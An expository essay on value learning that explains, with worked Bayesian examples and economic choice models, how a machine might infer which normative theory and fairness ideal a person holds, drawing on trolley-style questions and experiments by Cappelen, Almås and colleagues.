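# Value learning when the learner must choose among a few rival normative theories

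## What the learner is uncertain about

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what a person values from her choices, judgments or statements, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The idea comes from AI research, where hand-written goals tend to omit things their designers took for granted. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a proposal to train a system to recognise happiness in faces and voices, then have it maximise the happiness it recognises. The best plan by that measure is to manufacture vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures with happy expressions. Soares compares the difficulty of specifying what people value to that of identifying a cat in a video. Nobody can write down a formal test for cats, but a system can learn one from labelled examples, and perhaps it could learn what people value in the same indirect way.

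At a minimum, the learner would have to learn what general view, if any, a person holds about what makes an act right, and how much weight she gives to particular considerations within that view. For example, one person may be sure that fairness matters but unsure how much, while another doubts that it matters at all. The learner can be uncertain about both the view and the weights at once, and the two kinds of uncertainty call for different mathematics, because choosing among a handful of distinct hypotheses is a different task from estimating a quantity.

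Philosophers call the general views normative theories. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one whose consequences do most for well-being, counting everyone impartially. Familiar forms of deontology, or duty-based ethics, hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one person's serious one. Virtue ethics starts from character and asks what a charitable, honest or brave person would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a case in which someone needs help. A utilitarian will point to the well-being that helping produces, a deontologist to a moral rule, and a virtue ethicist to the benevolence of the act. All three help, so a machine that watches them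 learns nothing about which theory any of them holds.

### A choice of theory with a number inside it

A learner that knows which normative theory a person holds often still doesn't know which acts the person would consider permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes how deontologists disagree about catastrophes. An absolutist will not harm an innocent person, however many others die. A threshold deontologist keeps the prohibition up to a point and lets consequences decide beyond it. If the threshold lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand, one may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand, and defenders have struggled to answer. Critics also object that when the number of people at risk is one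 short of the threshold, it might be permissible to put one more person in danger so that killing an innocent person to save them all becomes permissible. Whether or not a particular threshold can be justified, the learner has to treat it as another unknown about the person.

Suppose a machine repeatedly asks someone whether it is permissible to cause one death to prevent n deaths, changing n each time. The machine considers two hypotheses about her. Under the *aggregation theory*, her answer is yes whenever n exceeds 1. Under the *threshold theory*, her answer is yes only if n is at least k, where k is equally likely to be 2, 5, 10, 50 or infinite (in which case the answer is always no). Under either theory, she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, because people misread questions and lose concentration.

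The theory is a discrete variable with two values. Only one of the two theories has the threshold k, which is ordered, so a person with k at 50 is stricter than one with k at 10. Other theories leave a continuous quantity unspecified. Prioritarians, for example, hold that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but they differ over how much more.

The line between the two levels is less firm than the notation suggests. With k at 2, the threshold theory gives exactly the same answers as the aggregation theory, so no question of this form can distinguish a person who just counts lives from one whose prohibition is extremely weak. At the other end, "never" is absolutism, which many philosophers would list as a separate theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports a strict proposal by Gustafsson and Torpman, who treat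 two views as versions of one theory only if the views could never disagree about what one ought to do. By that test the threshold theory is five theories, one of which is the same as the aggregation theory if judged only by these questions.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of a thing has credence 0.8 in it, and her credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, ought to sum to 1. Bayes' rule gives the change that evidence should make. Take each hypothesis in turn, multiply the credence it had before by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis holds, and divide by the total of these products over all the hypotheses:

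P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ total

Suppose the machine starts with credence 0.5 in each theory, which gives each value of k a credence of 0.1, and the person answers "yes" at n = 10.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of "yes" at n = 10 | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.608 |
| Threshold, k = 2 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.122 |
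| Threshold, k = 5 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.122 |
| Threshold, k = 10 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.122 |
| Threshold, k = 50 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Threshold, never | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

A single answer lowers the learner's credence in the threshold theory from 0.5 to about 0.39. Within that theory, the share of credence held by the two strictest settings also drops, from 40% to about 7%. The odds between the theories go from even to roughly 1.55 to 1 in favour of aggregation, a multiplier known as a Bayes factor. No hypothesis falls to zero, because with a 10% error rate the answer could be a mistake.

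The numbers in the second column were chosen arbitrarily. Bayesians disagree about how free such a choice is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting credences. Objective Bayesians want an even spread unless there is a reason against one, a principle that has long drawn objections. This example shows why. If the machine's designer lists absolutism as a third theory and spreads credence evenly over the three, the credence in "never" starts at a third instead of a tenth, though nobody has learned anything about the person.

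### Three meanings of one number

Say the credence in the aggregation theory now stands at 0.6. It matters a great deal what the 0.6 is about.

The uncertainty may be about which theory is true. For example, the machine or its designer may be 60% confident that the aggregation theory is the correct account of morality. This is the usual sense in philosophy. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how a decision-maker should act when she has some credence in each of several moral theories, assuming she already knows the relevant facts. Some philosophers, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, argue that her beliefs about basic moral principles have no bearing on what she ought to do.

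The 0.6 may instead be the machine's confidence that *this person* endorses the aggregation theory. Whether they do is a psychological fact, and the table above tracks the machine's confidence about it. The philosophers' reply does not apply here, because someone can think that moral beliefs never change what is right and still want to know which ones a person has.

A credence may also be the share of a population that holds a theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) defines credence as the extent to which a given society advocates a theory. Szabo and Modgil (2025) do much the same in *Accounting for Context*, where a population split evenly between a duty-based and a consequentialist view yields a credence of 0.5 in each. They list Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus among those who have used moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups.

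When the two theories conflict on a case, what the machine should do depends on what the 0.6 means. If it is the probability that one theory is true, the machine may make a moral mistake whichever theory it follows, so it has to weigh how bad each mistake would be. Asking the same person more questions helps only to the extent that her judgment is evidence about ethics. If 0.6 is the probability that she endorses the theory, the machine should usually ask her. A clear answer would remove the other 0.4, which reflected only the machine's ignorance of her view. If 0.6 is the share of people who hold the theory, there may be nothing left to find out, since a perfect census would also give 0.6. The other 40% are real people with a claim to be heard, so the problem becomes one of voting or compromise. A machine that mistakes a share for doubt about one person will override two in every five people,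 while one that makes the opposite mistake will give one person a compromise between her own view and one she does not hold.

Published work switches between these readings fairly freely. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained software agents on small trolley problems, with each agent's credence split between theories. They define credence as the degree of belief of the agent or its designer, then allow a survey of stakeholders to set it, and later describe it as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours a theory. The switching does not affect their results, because they hold the credences fixed and the calculation is the same wherever the numbers came from. It would matter if an agent revised its credences from experience, which they leave for later research, because an ethical argument, a user's answer and a new opinion poll are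 evidence for different things.

Szabo and Modgil use the word even more loosely. They imagine FROBO, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country, which can reach either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. FROBO has too little computing power to forecast the effects of saving the insulin, so they lower the credence in utilitarianism for that option. Bad forecasts are a fair worry, but the robot's limits don't make utilitarianism less plausible or change anyone's moral views. A learner that used the same number to record both these limits and a person's moral views could no longer tell the two apart.

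*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes estimating the value systems of individual members from aggregating them into one for the whole society. Its own method is intermediate, with a separate value system for each of several groups.

None of the three readings quite fits a person who has not made up her mind, and MacAskill and colleagues think this describes most of us. In their example, Alice has £20, which would buy either a meal out or four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows these facts but cannot say whether she must give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Alice is unsure about a quantity, but someone else may be torn between whole theories. If she is 60% inclined to the aggregation theory and 40% to the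 threshold theory, then "she endorses aggregation" and "she endorses a threshold" are both false. The learner could be certain about her state of mind and still record 0.6, because the number would now describe that state, which makes it one more continuous parameter to estimate. Asking her more questions will not move it towards 0 or 1. A machine that picks the likelier theory for her settles a question she has left open, and if she says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, a model with a 10% error rate will treat one of the answers as a mistake.

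### Endorsing a principle and acting on it

People also sometimes fail to do what they say one should. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets had participants decide whether to give an electric shock to one mouse or let five other mice receive it. The participants did not know the shock was fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict their choices, but did predict some of what they thought and felt while deciding. In a later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues had participants choose whether to let two people receive painful shocks or shock a third person instead. This time, hypothetical answers predicted behaviour moderately well.

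In the later experiment, each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the harm fairly among the possible victims. If participants were answering the same question each time with an independent 10% chance of error, their two answers would differ only 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A higher error rate would fit the result, but it would treat deliberate switches as mistakes. These participants cared about whom they had already hurt, and neither the aggregation theory nor the threshold theory includes that consideration.

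*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) also found that real moral decisions sharply contradicted hypothetical ones. As the researchers added context to the hypothetical question, answers moved closer to real behaviour, so part of the gap comes from questions that omit details such as how much the person stands to gain. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, describes findings on the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a trolley from killing several people is to push a man into its path. Most people's judgments followed duty-based reasoning, but their actions in the simulated scene followed utilitarian reasoning. A machine that learned from their judgments would lean towards the threshold theory, while one that learned from their actions would lean towards aggregation.

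Neither a person's actions nor her stated principles are automatically authoritative. An action can reflect fear or self-interest, and a person can repeat a principle she has never tested. The question in the running example is about what one *may* do, so the resulting credences concern the principle she endorses. They don't reliably predict what she would do if she were at the switch.

### Why work from a short list at all

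Human values seem far too varied to be captured by two hypotheses, or even ten. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) lists fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech and the survival of the tiger among the things people care about, and doubts that any simple principle covers them. He grants that if values did reduce to a few principles, predicting them would be fairly easy. Otherwise it is hard, because people never have occasion to display most of their values. He would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had occasion to show it. Statistical methods that generalise from past choices need a great deal of data, and they provide no basis for prediction when a situation has no precedent. He proposes inferring values from one another instead. For example, someone who wants to avoid flu and thinks a vaccine helps will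 probably want the vaccine.

Suppose a learner wants to know whether a person would cause a death to save n people, for each n from 2 to 100. Without a theory, it has 99 separate yes-or-no facts to establish, and 2<sup>99</sup> patterns of answers are possible. The two theories together allow only five. The learner can also infer a "yes" at 1,000 from a "yes" at 10, since on either theory anyone who would cause a death to save ten people would do it to save a thousand.

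A theory is also easier for the person whose values are being learned to check. She can read and reject the sentence "You think causing a death is wrong unless it saves at least fifty people", which is hard to do with several thousand fitted weights. Limiting the learner to a list of theories also prevents some accidental errors. Soares retells an old story of a classifier that seemed to have learned to find tanks in photographs of woodland but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. A learner whose only hypotheses are ethical theories cannot make that particular mistake, but the right answer may be missing from its list.

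Scientists who build models face both layers of this uncertainty. Luca Zanetti, a philosopher of science writing for the London School of Economics in 2023, distinguishes uncertainty about the form of a model's equations, such as whether they include every relevant variable, from uncertainty about the values of their parameters. Whether a person holds the aggregation or the threshold theory is uncertainty about form, and the size of k is uncertainty about a parameter. Zanetti suggests that at least some moral uncertainty should be treated like the risk of relying on a wrong model. The parallel is closest when the credence is about which theory the person endorses, because the person's answers then serve as measurements, and much looser when it is about which theory is true, because nobody agrees on what would count as a measurement. Scientists also haven't settled how to handle uncertainty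 about models. Some doubt that probabilities can represent it at all, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has gradually moved from precise probabilities towards verbal grades of confidence, from "very low" to "very high".

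## Turning an ethical theory into predictions of a person's choices

To apply Bayes' rule, the learner needs the probability of each possible answer under each theory, which ethical theories do not provide. Utilitarianism, for example, ranks acts but does not predict how often a tired or distracted utilitarian will pick the wrong one. The running example assumed a flat 10% error rate. Economists who study choice have a more general method with four steps.

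The modeller first lists the features of a situation that matter under the theory. Under the aggregation theory, only the number of deaths matters. Under the threshold theory, it also matters whether the person causes a death or merely fails to prevent one. Features left off the list, such as the victims' ages, cannot affect the predictions.

The modeller then combines the features into a score for each option, or into a verdict on whether the option is permissible. The threshold theory gives only a verdict, while the aggregation theory naturally gives scores. Causing one death to prevent n deaths saves n − 1 lives on balance, so acting scores n − 1 and standing by scores 0.

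The next step is to add parameters for whatever the theory leaves unspecified. The threshold theory has the parameter k, while a theory that balances several considerations would have a weight for each one.

Last comes a choice rule, the formula that turns scores or verdicts into probabilities. The most common one is the softmax, which economists call the logit:

P(a) = exp(λV(a)) ÷ Σ exp(λV(b))

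V(a) is the score of option a, and the sum runs over every available option b. The noise parameter λ sets how closely choices follow scores. At λ = 0 the person picks at random, and when λ is large she almost always picks the highest-scoring option. She makes mistakes most often when the options have similar scores. For example, with λ at 0.3, someone who holds the aggregation theory says "yes" 57% of the time when n is 2 and 94% of the time when n is 10.

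Economists derive the formula by assuming that each option's score receives a random nudge, drawn from a bell-like curve called the extreme-value distribution, and that the person takes the option with the highest resulting score. The flat 10% error of the running example belongs to a different model, in which she usually follows her theory but occasionally makes an error, however much is at stake. Economists call such an error a tremble. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) combines the two models, with random nudges for close calls and a tremble for plain errors.

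With a softmax, doubling every score and halving λ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a learner cannot tell from choices alone whether a person cares a great deal but chooses erratically or cares mildly but chooses consistently. Modellers usually fix λ by convention and interpret the scores relative to it.

### What a score leaves out

In *Models of moral decision making*, Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff (2021) point out that economists designed choice models for consumers choosing what they like best within a budget, not for people trying to do what is right. They still consider moral choice models an obvious candidate for giving artificial agents a moral compass. The models fit some ethical theories better than others.

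Scoring actions numerically distorts a theory of duties more than it distorts other theories. Suppose the modeller represents a prohibition on killing as a penalty worth 50 lives. Killing one person to save n others then scores n − 1 − 50, which is positive once n exceeds 51, so the model describes a threshold deontologist instead of an absolutist. Any finite penalty has the same effect at some n. An infinite penalty preserves the absolutism, but it gives a "yes" a probability of exactly zero, so a single careless "yes" would permanently rule out absolutism. Modellers usually keep the absolute verdict and add a tremble, a small probability of answering by mistake, as the running example does for a person whose answer is always "never".

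Permissions cause a further problem when the learner observes behaviour instead of asking for judgments. If a theory permits two options and requires neither, it doesn't predict which one the person will choose. The modeller has to add an assumption from outside the theory, perhaps that each option is equally likely or that the person prefers the less demanding one.

Virtue ethics loses its subject matter, motive and character, when it is reduced to predictions of choices. If a modeller scores acts by how much they help and calls the score benevolence, someone who gives £100 out of kindness gets the same score as someone who gives £100 to impress a colleague. The data are identical, but a virtue ethicist would judge the two very differently.

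Economists have also used Kant's ethics to model people's choices. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) gives each type of participant one weight for Kantian moral concern and another for the dislike of being better off than others. When the participants are sorted into two types, both show some Kantian concern. Kant did not think of the moral law as something to trade off against income, though the model may well be a good description of how people behave.

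### How the choice rule can decide the result

The noise model can determine which theory the evidence favours. Suppose the person in the running example answers "no" at n = 2, "yes" at n = 10 and "yes" at n = 50. The table gives the probability of those three answers under each theory. For the threshold theory, this probability is an average over the five possible values of k.

| Assumption about errors | Aggregation | Threshold | Result |
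|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 10% for both theories | 0.081 | 0.326 | 4 to 1 for threshold |
| Softmax for aggregation, flat 10% for threshold | 0.399 | 0.326 | 1.2 to 1 for aggregation |
| Softmax for both | 0.399 | 0.300 | 1.3 to 1 for aggregation |

The softmax rows use λ = 0.3, and the last row gives acting a score of n − k under the threshold theory. The answers are the same in every row, but the explanation of the "no" at n = 2 differs. With flat errors, someone who holds the aggregation theory would give that answer only one time in ten. With the softmax, saving two lives and losing one is a close call, so she would say "no" 43% of the time.

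Neither ethical theory determines which assumption is right, so the learner has to get evidence about the noise itself, for example by repeating a question. If she hesitates and switches her answer at n = 2 but never at n = 50, her errors depend on the stakes, and the assumption of a flat error rate is wrong.

### An experiment with three ideals of fairness

This method has been tested thoroughly on choices about money. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) simultaneously estimated how common three ideals of fairness are and how heavily people weigh fairness against their own income. Earlier experiments could not do this well. In the standard dictator game, one player divides money provided by the experimenter, and nearly everyone agrees that an equal split is fair. People's ideals lead to different divisions only when someone has produced the money.

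The participants were 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each received 300 kroner, about $50, and was randomly assigned a rate of return that would either double or quadruple any money they invested. The students chose how much to invest in each of two games (0, 100 or 200 kroner) and kept the rest. In each game, a student faced an anonymous opponent, saw both investments and both rates, and proposed how to divide everything the pair had produced. A random draw then determined which game and which proposal counted for real money. Students were paid through a system of codes, so neither the researchers nor the other students could find out what anyone earned. A software fault spoiled one pair's decisions, which left 190 decisions.

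Students controlled their investment but not their rate of return. Write q₁ and q₂ for the two investments, a₁ and a₂ for the rates, and X for the total produced. Each ideal then assigns the first player a fair income m:

- Strict egalitarianism: m = X ÷ 2. Everyone gets the same, whatever they did.
- Libertarianism: m = a₁q₁. Each player keeps what they produced, including the part that came from a lucky rate.
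- Liberal egalitarianism: m = X × q₁ ÷ (q₁ + q₂). People answer for their choices but not for their luck, so each player's share of the total matches their share of the investment.

The experiment produced four kinds of situation. The amounts below are examples of what each ideal would have the first player keep, in kroner.

| Situation | Example | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Decisions |
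|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same investment, same rate | Both invest 100 and double it | 200 | 200 | 200 | 44 |
| Different investment, same rate | 200 against 100, both doubled | 300 | 400 | 400 | 50 |
| Same investment, different rate | Both invest 100; quadrupled against doubled | 300 | 300 | 400 | 54 |
| Both different | 200 quadrupled against 100 doubled | 500 | 667 | 800 | 42 |

No student follows an ideal for nothing, because every krone offered is a krone lost. The researchers therefore assumed that a student who keeps y gets a utility of

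V(y) = γy − β(y − m)² ÷ 2X

The γy term is the value of the money. The other term is the cost of departing from the fair amount, and because of the square, taking 200 kroner too much feels four times as bad as taking 100 too much. The weight β differs from student to student. Setting the slope of V to zero gives the student's best choice, provided it leaves the opponent something:

y = m + γX ÷ β

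Each student keeps what she thinks is fair, plus a fixed fraction of the total. The extra is close to zero when β is very large, and she keeps everything when β is zero. At the median of the estimates, the extra is about 13% of the total. A strict egalitarian dividing 1,000 kroner would then like to keep about 630, but the model only allows steps of 50 kroner, so her best choice is to keep 650 and offer 350.

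The softmax turns these utilities into a probability for every possible division. There is no separate λ, because the model fixes the noise, so large values of γ and β mean that choices follow the formula closely. Some noise was unavoidable, as two students made choices that the formula could not produce under any of the ideals. The probability of a student's decisions is then

L = Σ shareₖ × ∫ P(her decisions | k, β) f(β) dβ

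k stands for an ideal, shareₖ is the proportion of students who hold it, and f is the distribution of β across students, which the researchers assumed to be log-normal. The sum runs over the discrete unknown, k, and the integral over the continuous one, β. Economists call this a mixed logit, and a computer searches for the shares and the distribution of β that make all the decisions together most probable. Other researchers use a mixed logit with no discrete part. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), for example, gives each participant a continuous weight on each of several notions of fairness.

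The best-fitting shares were 43.5% strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians, with standard errors of between 7 and 9 percentage points. Dropping any one ideal made the fit much worse. Even dropping the libertarian ideal, which had the smallest share, made the data about half a million times less probable. The shares of the two remaining groups then rose to 51% and 49%, because estimated shares always depend on which ideals the model includes.

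The students varied widely in how much weight they gave fairness. About 35% cared so little about it that their most common choice was to keep everything, while another 35% acted mostly as their ideal required. The rest fell in between. Because most people compromise, the estimated share of strict egalitarians is well above 27%, the share of offers that were equal.

Cappelen and colleagues tested whether students simply adopt whichever ideal pays them best in each situation. A student who did this could justify keeping 59% of the total, on average, in situations where the ideals can disagree, compared with 50% where they all recommend an equal split. Students in fact kept 73% and 71% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. The test cannot rule out that some students were opportunists, but it supports treating a person's ideal as a stable trait and selfishness as a separate influence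 on their choices.

### Shares for the group, little about the individual

The researchers say they cannot classify individual students. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the ideals implied, and each of those 75 might hold a demanding ideal weakly or a lenient one strongly.

Suppose the first player keeps 900 of the 1,000 kroner in the last situation in the table. She may be a strict egalitarian who takes 400 more than her fair share, a liberal egalitarian who takes 233 more, or a libertarian who takes 100 more. Each ideal fits her choice exactly, given a suitable β. If she keeps all 1,000, as happened in 31% of the decisions, the learner can infer little except that β is low. On the published estimates, and ignoring the random noise, the probabilities that she holds each ideal, in the same order, move from 43.5%, 38.1% and 18.4% to roughly 39%, 39% and 22%.

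A second decision helps, because the fraction of the total she takes beyond the fair amount should stay the same. Suppose the player who kept 900 now divides 600 kroner, after both players invested equally and she got a higher rate of return by luck. The formula predicts that she would keep 540 as a strict egalitarian, 440 as a liberal egalitarian and 460 as a libertarian. But all but six of the 190 proposals were in round hundreds, and rounding alone hides much of a difference like that.

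The researchers estimated the shares from how offers change as investments and rates change. The average offer couldn't help, because the fair offers of two opponents always add up to the total, so every ideal implies an average offer of half. Each student's decisions reveal little about this pattern, but 190 decisions are enough to estimate three shares. Pooling works because the errors of many people partly cancel, but this doesn't help with a single person who has made two decisions.

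A machine that serves one person needs to identify that person's ideal, which this experiment could not do reliably. If the machine had only the share of students holding each ideal and assumed that its user held the most common one, it would be wrong about 56.5% of students, even if the shares were exact. It can instead use the shares as its starting credences and then gather many decisions from the user herself. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* offers a way to check whether a model has sorted people successfully. If the model captures the types well, most people's probabilities of belonging to a given type should be close to 0 or 1. The same paper stops at two types because its design is better suited to estimates for a group than for each participant.

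### Measuring ideals by design

Much of the later work by the same group of economists removes self-interest from the experiment by having a spectator divide money between two strangers. There is then no β to separate from the spectator's ideal, and a spectator who thinks an equal split is fair can choose one without giving up any money.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each made one real decision about a pair of online workers, one of whom had earned $6 and the other nothing. For some spectators, a lottery had picked the winner (the Luck treatment), and for others, the more productive worker had won (Merit). In a third treatment, a lottery again picked the winner, but each dollar given to the loser cost the winner two dollars.

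The researchers randomly assigned spectators to treatments, so the groups were comparable and the researchers could read the share of each type directly from the percentages. The egalitarian share is the percentage who split equally even under Merit. The libertarian share is the percentage who leave everything with the winner under Luck. The share of meritocrats, the new name for the middle position, is the percentage who give the winner more under Merit minus the percentage who do so under Luck. The calculation needs no utility function or softmax, but it assumes that hardly anyone would accept inequality from luck while rejecting it from merit.

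*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants cared much more about the source of inequality than about the cost of redistribution, and countries differed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports the shares from the version of that study published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026.

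| Sample | Method | Egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian or meritocrat | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian business students, 2007 | Estimated with a mixed logit | 43.5% | 38.1% | 18.4% |
| United States, 2020 | Measured by design | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% |
| Norway, 2020 | Measured by design | 35.6% | 42.5% | 13.8% |
| 60 countries, 2026 | Measured by design | 27% | 37% | 37% |

Normative views vary greatly between countries. Rutar reports that 70% of Canadians count as meritocrats and 71% of Chinese respondents as libertarians. A learner that took its starting credences from Norwegian students would be badly wrong about most of the world.

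The rows are not strictly comparable because the labels changed meaning. The liberal egalitarians of 2007 rewarded a free choice to invest, whereas the meritocrats reward productivity, which may depend heavily on talent that nobody chose. The meaning of "libertarian" changed more. In 2007 it meant giving people what they had produced, but in the spectator experiments it means leaving the existing division alone, and Almås and colleagues accept a referee's remark that they define it as finding the status quo fair. People who are unsure, uninterested or reluctant to interfere with strangers' pay may also leave the division alone, and the method classifies anyone who does so as a libertarian. Dropping the softmax therefore moved errors into the shares rather than removing them.

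The method can classify some individuals but not others. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), in slides on the 60-country project, describe a design in which each respondent makes a single decision in one of the three treatments. A respondent who splits equally under Merit counts as an egalitarian, and one who leaves the winner everything under Luck counts as a libertarian. But someone who splits equally under Luck may be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, and someone who leaves the winner everything under Merit may be a meritocrat or a libertarian. No respondent can be identified as a meritocrat, because the share of meritocrats is estimated from the difference between two groups. With 65,000 participants, the study measures whole countries well, but one decision gives less information about a person's ideal than two would.

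The group still uses statistical estimation, however. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study of Norwegian schoolchildren that estimated what share of each age group held each view of fairness. Most fifth graders were egalitarians, and from the seventh grade onwards most children were meritocrats. A later experiment with 15-year-olds was designed to identify egalitarians directly, but it offered only one choice, between splitting the earnings equally and leaving them as they were, so it could not separate meritocrats from libertarians.

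A learner with one user can put her in the spectator's position and ask her about both treatments. Suppose she splits equally under both Luck and Merit, and each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip. If the learner starts from the American shares, setting aside the people who fit none of the three views, its credence that she is an egalitarian is 77%. If it starts from the Norwegian shares, its credence is 88%. These two answers reveal more about her view of fairness than the whole 2007 experiment could for most of its students, though the result still depends on the starting population. But they contain no information about how much of her own money she would give up for fairness, which a machine managing her finances would also need.

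Some people will not fit any of the three views, including about 18% of Americans and 8% of Norwegians in the 2020 study. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) found that a large share of Ivy League business students also fit none of them, and describe many of these students as weak meritocrats.

### When the mistake is about the facts

Both the softmax and the tremble treat errors as random. If a person instead reasons badly in a consistent direction, a learner can attribute the wrong ideal to her however many answers it collects. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, studied spectators who saw what two workers had earned but did not know how much of it came from performance and how much from luck. A meritocrat should estimate performance by combining the earnings with what is known about workers in general, giving some weight to each.

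People often misjudge the workers' performance in one of two ways. Some ignore the earnings and assume that both workers performed equally well. A meritocrat who does this splits the money equally, as an egalitarian would. Others treat earnings as a direct measure of performance and forget how much luck was involved. A meritocrat who does this leaves the money where it is, as a libertarian would.

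Cappelen and his co-authors estimated a model in which spectators could differ both in their ideal and in how they update their beliefs. They found that most spectators were meritocrats who did not update as Bayes' rule requires, and this model fitted the choices better than one in which everyone reasons correctly. They had also paid spectators to state their beliefs accurately, and the way those stated beliefs changed closely matched the updating they had estimated from choices alone.

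Meritocrats who misjudge the facts may divide money as egalitarians or libertarians would, but they would want different help from a machine. Someone who splits equally because she is wrong about who worked harder would presumably change her mind on learning the truth, but a machine that had classified her as an egalitarian would keep splitting equally on her behalf. To avoid this, the machine can give her full information before she chooses, as the earlier spectator experiments did, or ask what she believes about the workers as well as how she would divide the money.

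## Weighing one theory against another with Bayes' rule

With a 10% error rate, the aggregation theory assigns one probability to any set of answers, but the threshold theory assigns five, one for each value of k. The learner has to reduce these five to a single probability before it can compare the theories.

It does so by averaging. Each of the five probabilities counts in proportion to the learner's credence in that value of k before it heard any answers. The result is the theory's marginal likelihood:

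P(answers | theory) = Σ P(answers | k, theory) × P(k | theory)

For a continuous parameter, such as the weight a person gives to fairness, an integral replaces the sum. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, write the general form as

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

where y is the data, M is a model and θ stands for all its parameters. The parameters drop out, leaving a number that depends only on the model, the data and the credences the learner started with, which statisticians call the prior. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two theories' marginal likelihoods, and it converts the odds before the evidence into the odds after it:

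posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

### Two sets of answers

Suppose the machine asks whether it is permissible to cause one death to prevent 100 deaths, then 20, then 3. The table gives the probability of each of two possible sets of replies.

| Hypothesis | Yes at 100, yes at 20, no at 3 | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, k = 2 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| Threshold, k = 5 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
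| Threshold, k = 10 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| Threshold, k = 50 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Threshold, never | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| **Threshold theory, average of the five** | **0.326** | **0.180** |
| **Aggregation theory** | **0.081** | **0.729** |

Each entry is a product of three factors, each 0.9 if the answer fits the hypothesis and 0.1 if it doesn't. If she says "no" at 3, the Bayes factor is 0.326 ÷ 0.081, or about 4 in favour of the threshold theory. From even odds, the learner's credence in that theory rises to about 0.80. If she says "yes" every time, the Bayes factor is about 4 in favour of the aggregation theory, and the learner's credence in it rises to about 0.80.

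The second result counts against the threshold theory, even though the theory with k at 2 fits three yeses exactly as well as its rival does. This is because the learner did not know beforehand that k was 2. It gave that value only a fifth of its credence within the theory, and the other four values made three yeses improbable.

Comparing the theories at their best-fitting values would avoid the apparent unfairness but create a worse problem. Setting k = 2 reproduces the aggregation theory's predictions, so the best-fitting threshold always predicts what the person says at least as well as aggregation does. A learner that compared best fits could therefore never find evidence for aggregation, the simpler theory.

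### The price of flexibility

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and under any theory their probabilities add up to 1. The aggregation theory assigns 73% to three yeses. The threshold theory spreads 87% over four sets of answers, one for each place where a person might switch from "no" to "yes". A theory that allows for more outcomes must make each of them less probable on average, so the answers support it less than a more definite theory whose prediction turns out to be right. The averaging already penalizes complexity, so no separate penalty is needed.

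The penalty depends on how much the parameters change the predictions, and the number of parameters can be a poor guide to that. If k could only be 5 or 10, the threshold theory would still have a parameter, but both values would predict the same answers to these three questions, so the theory would lose nothing by leaving k open.

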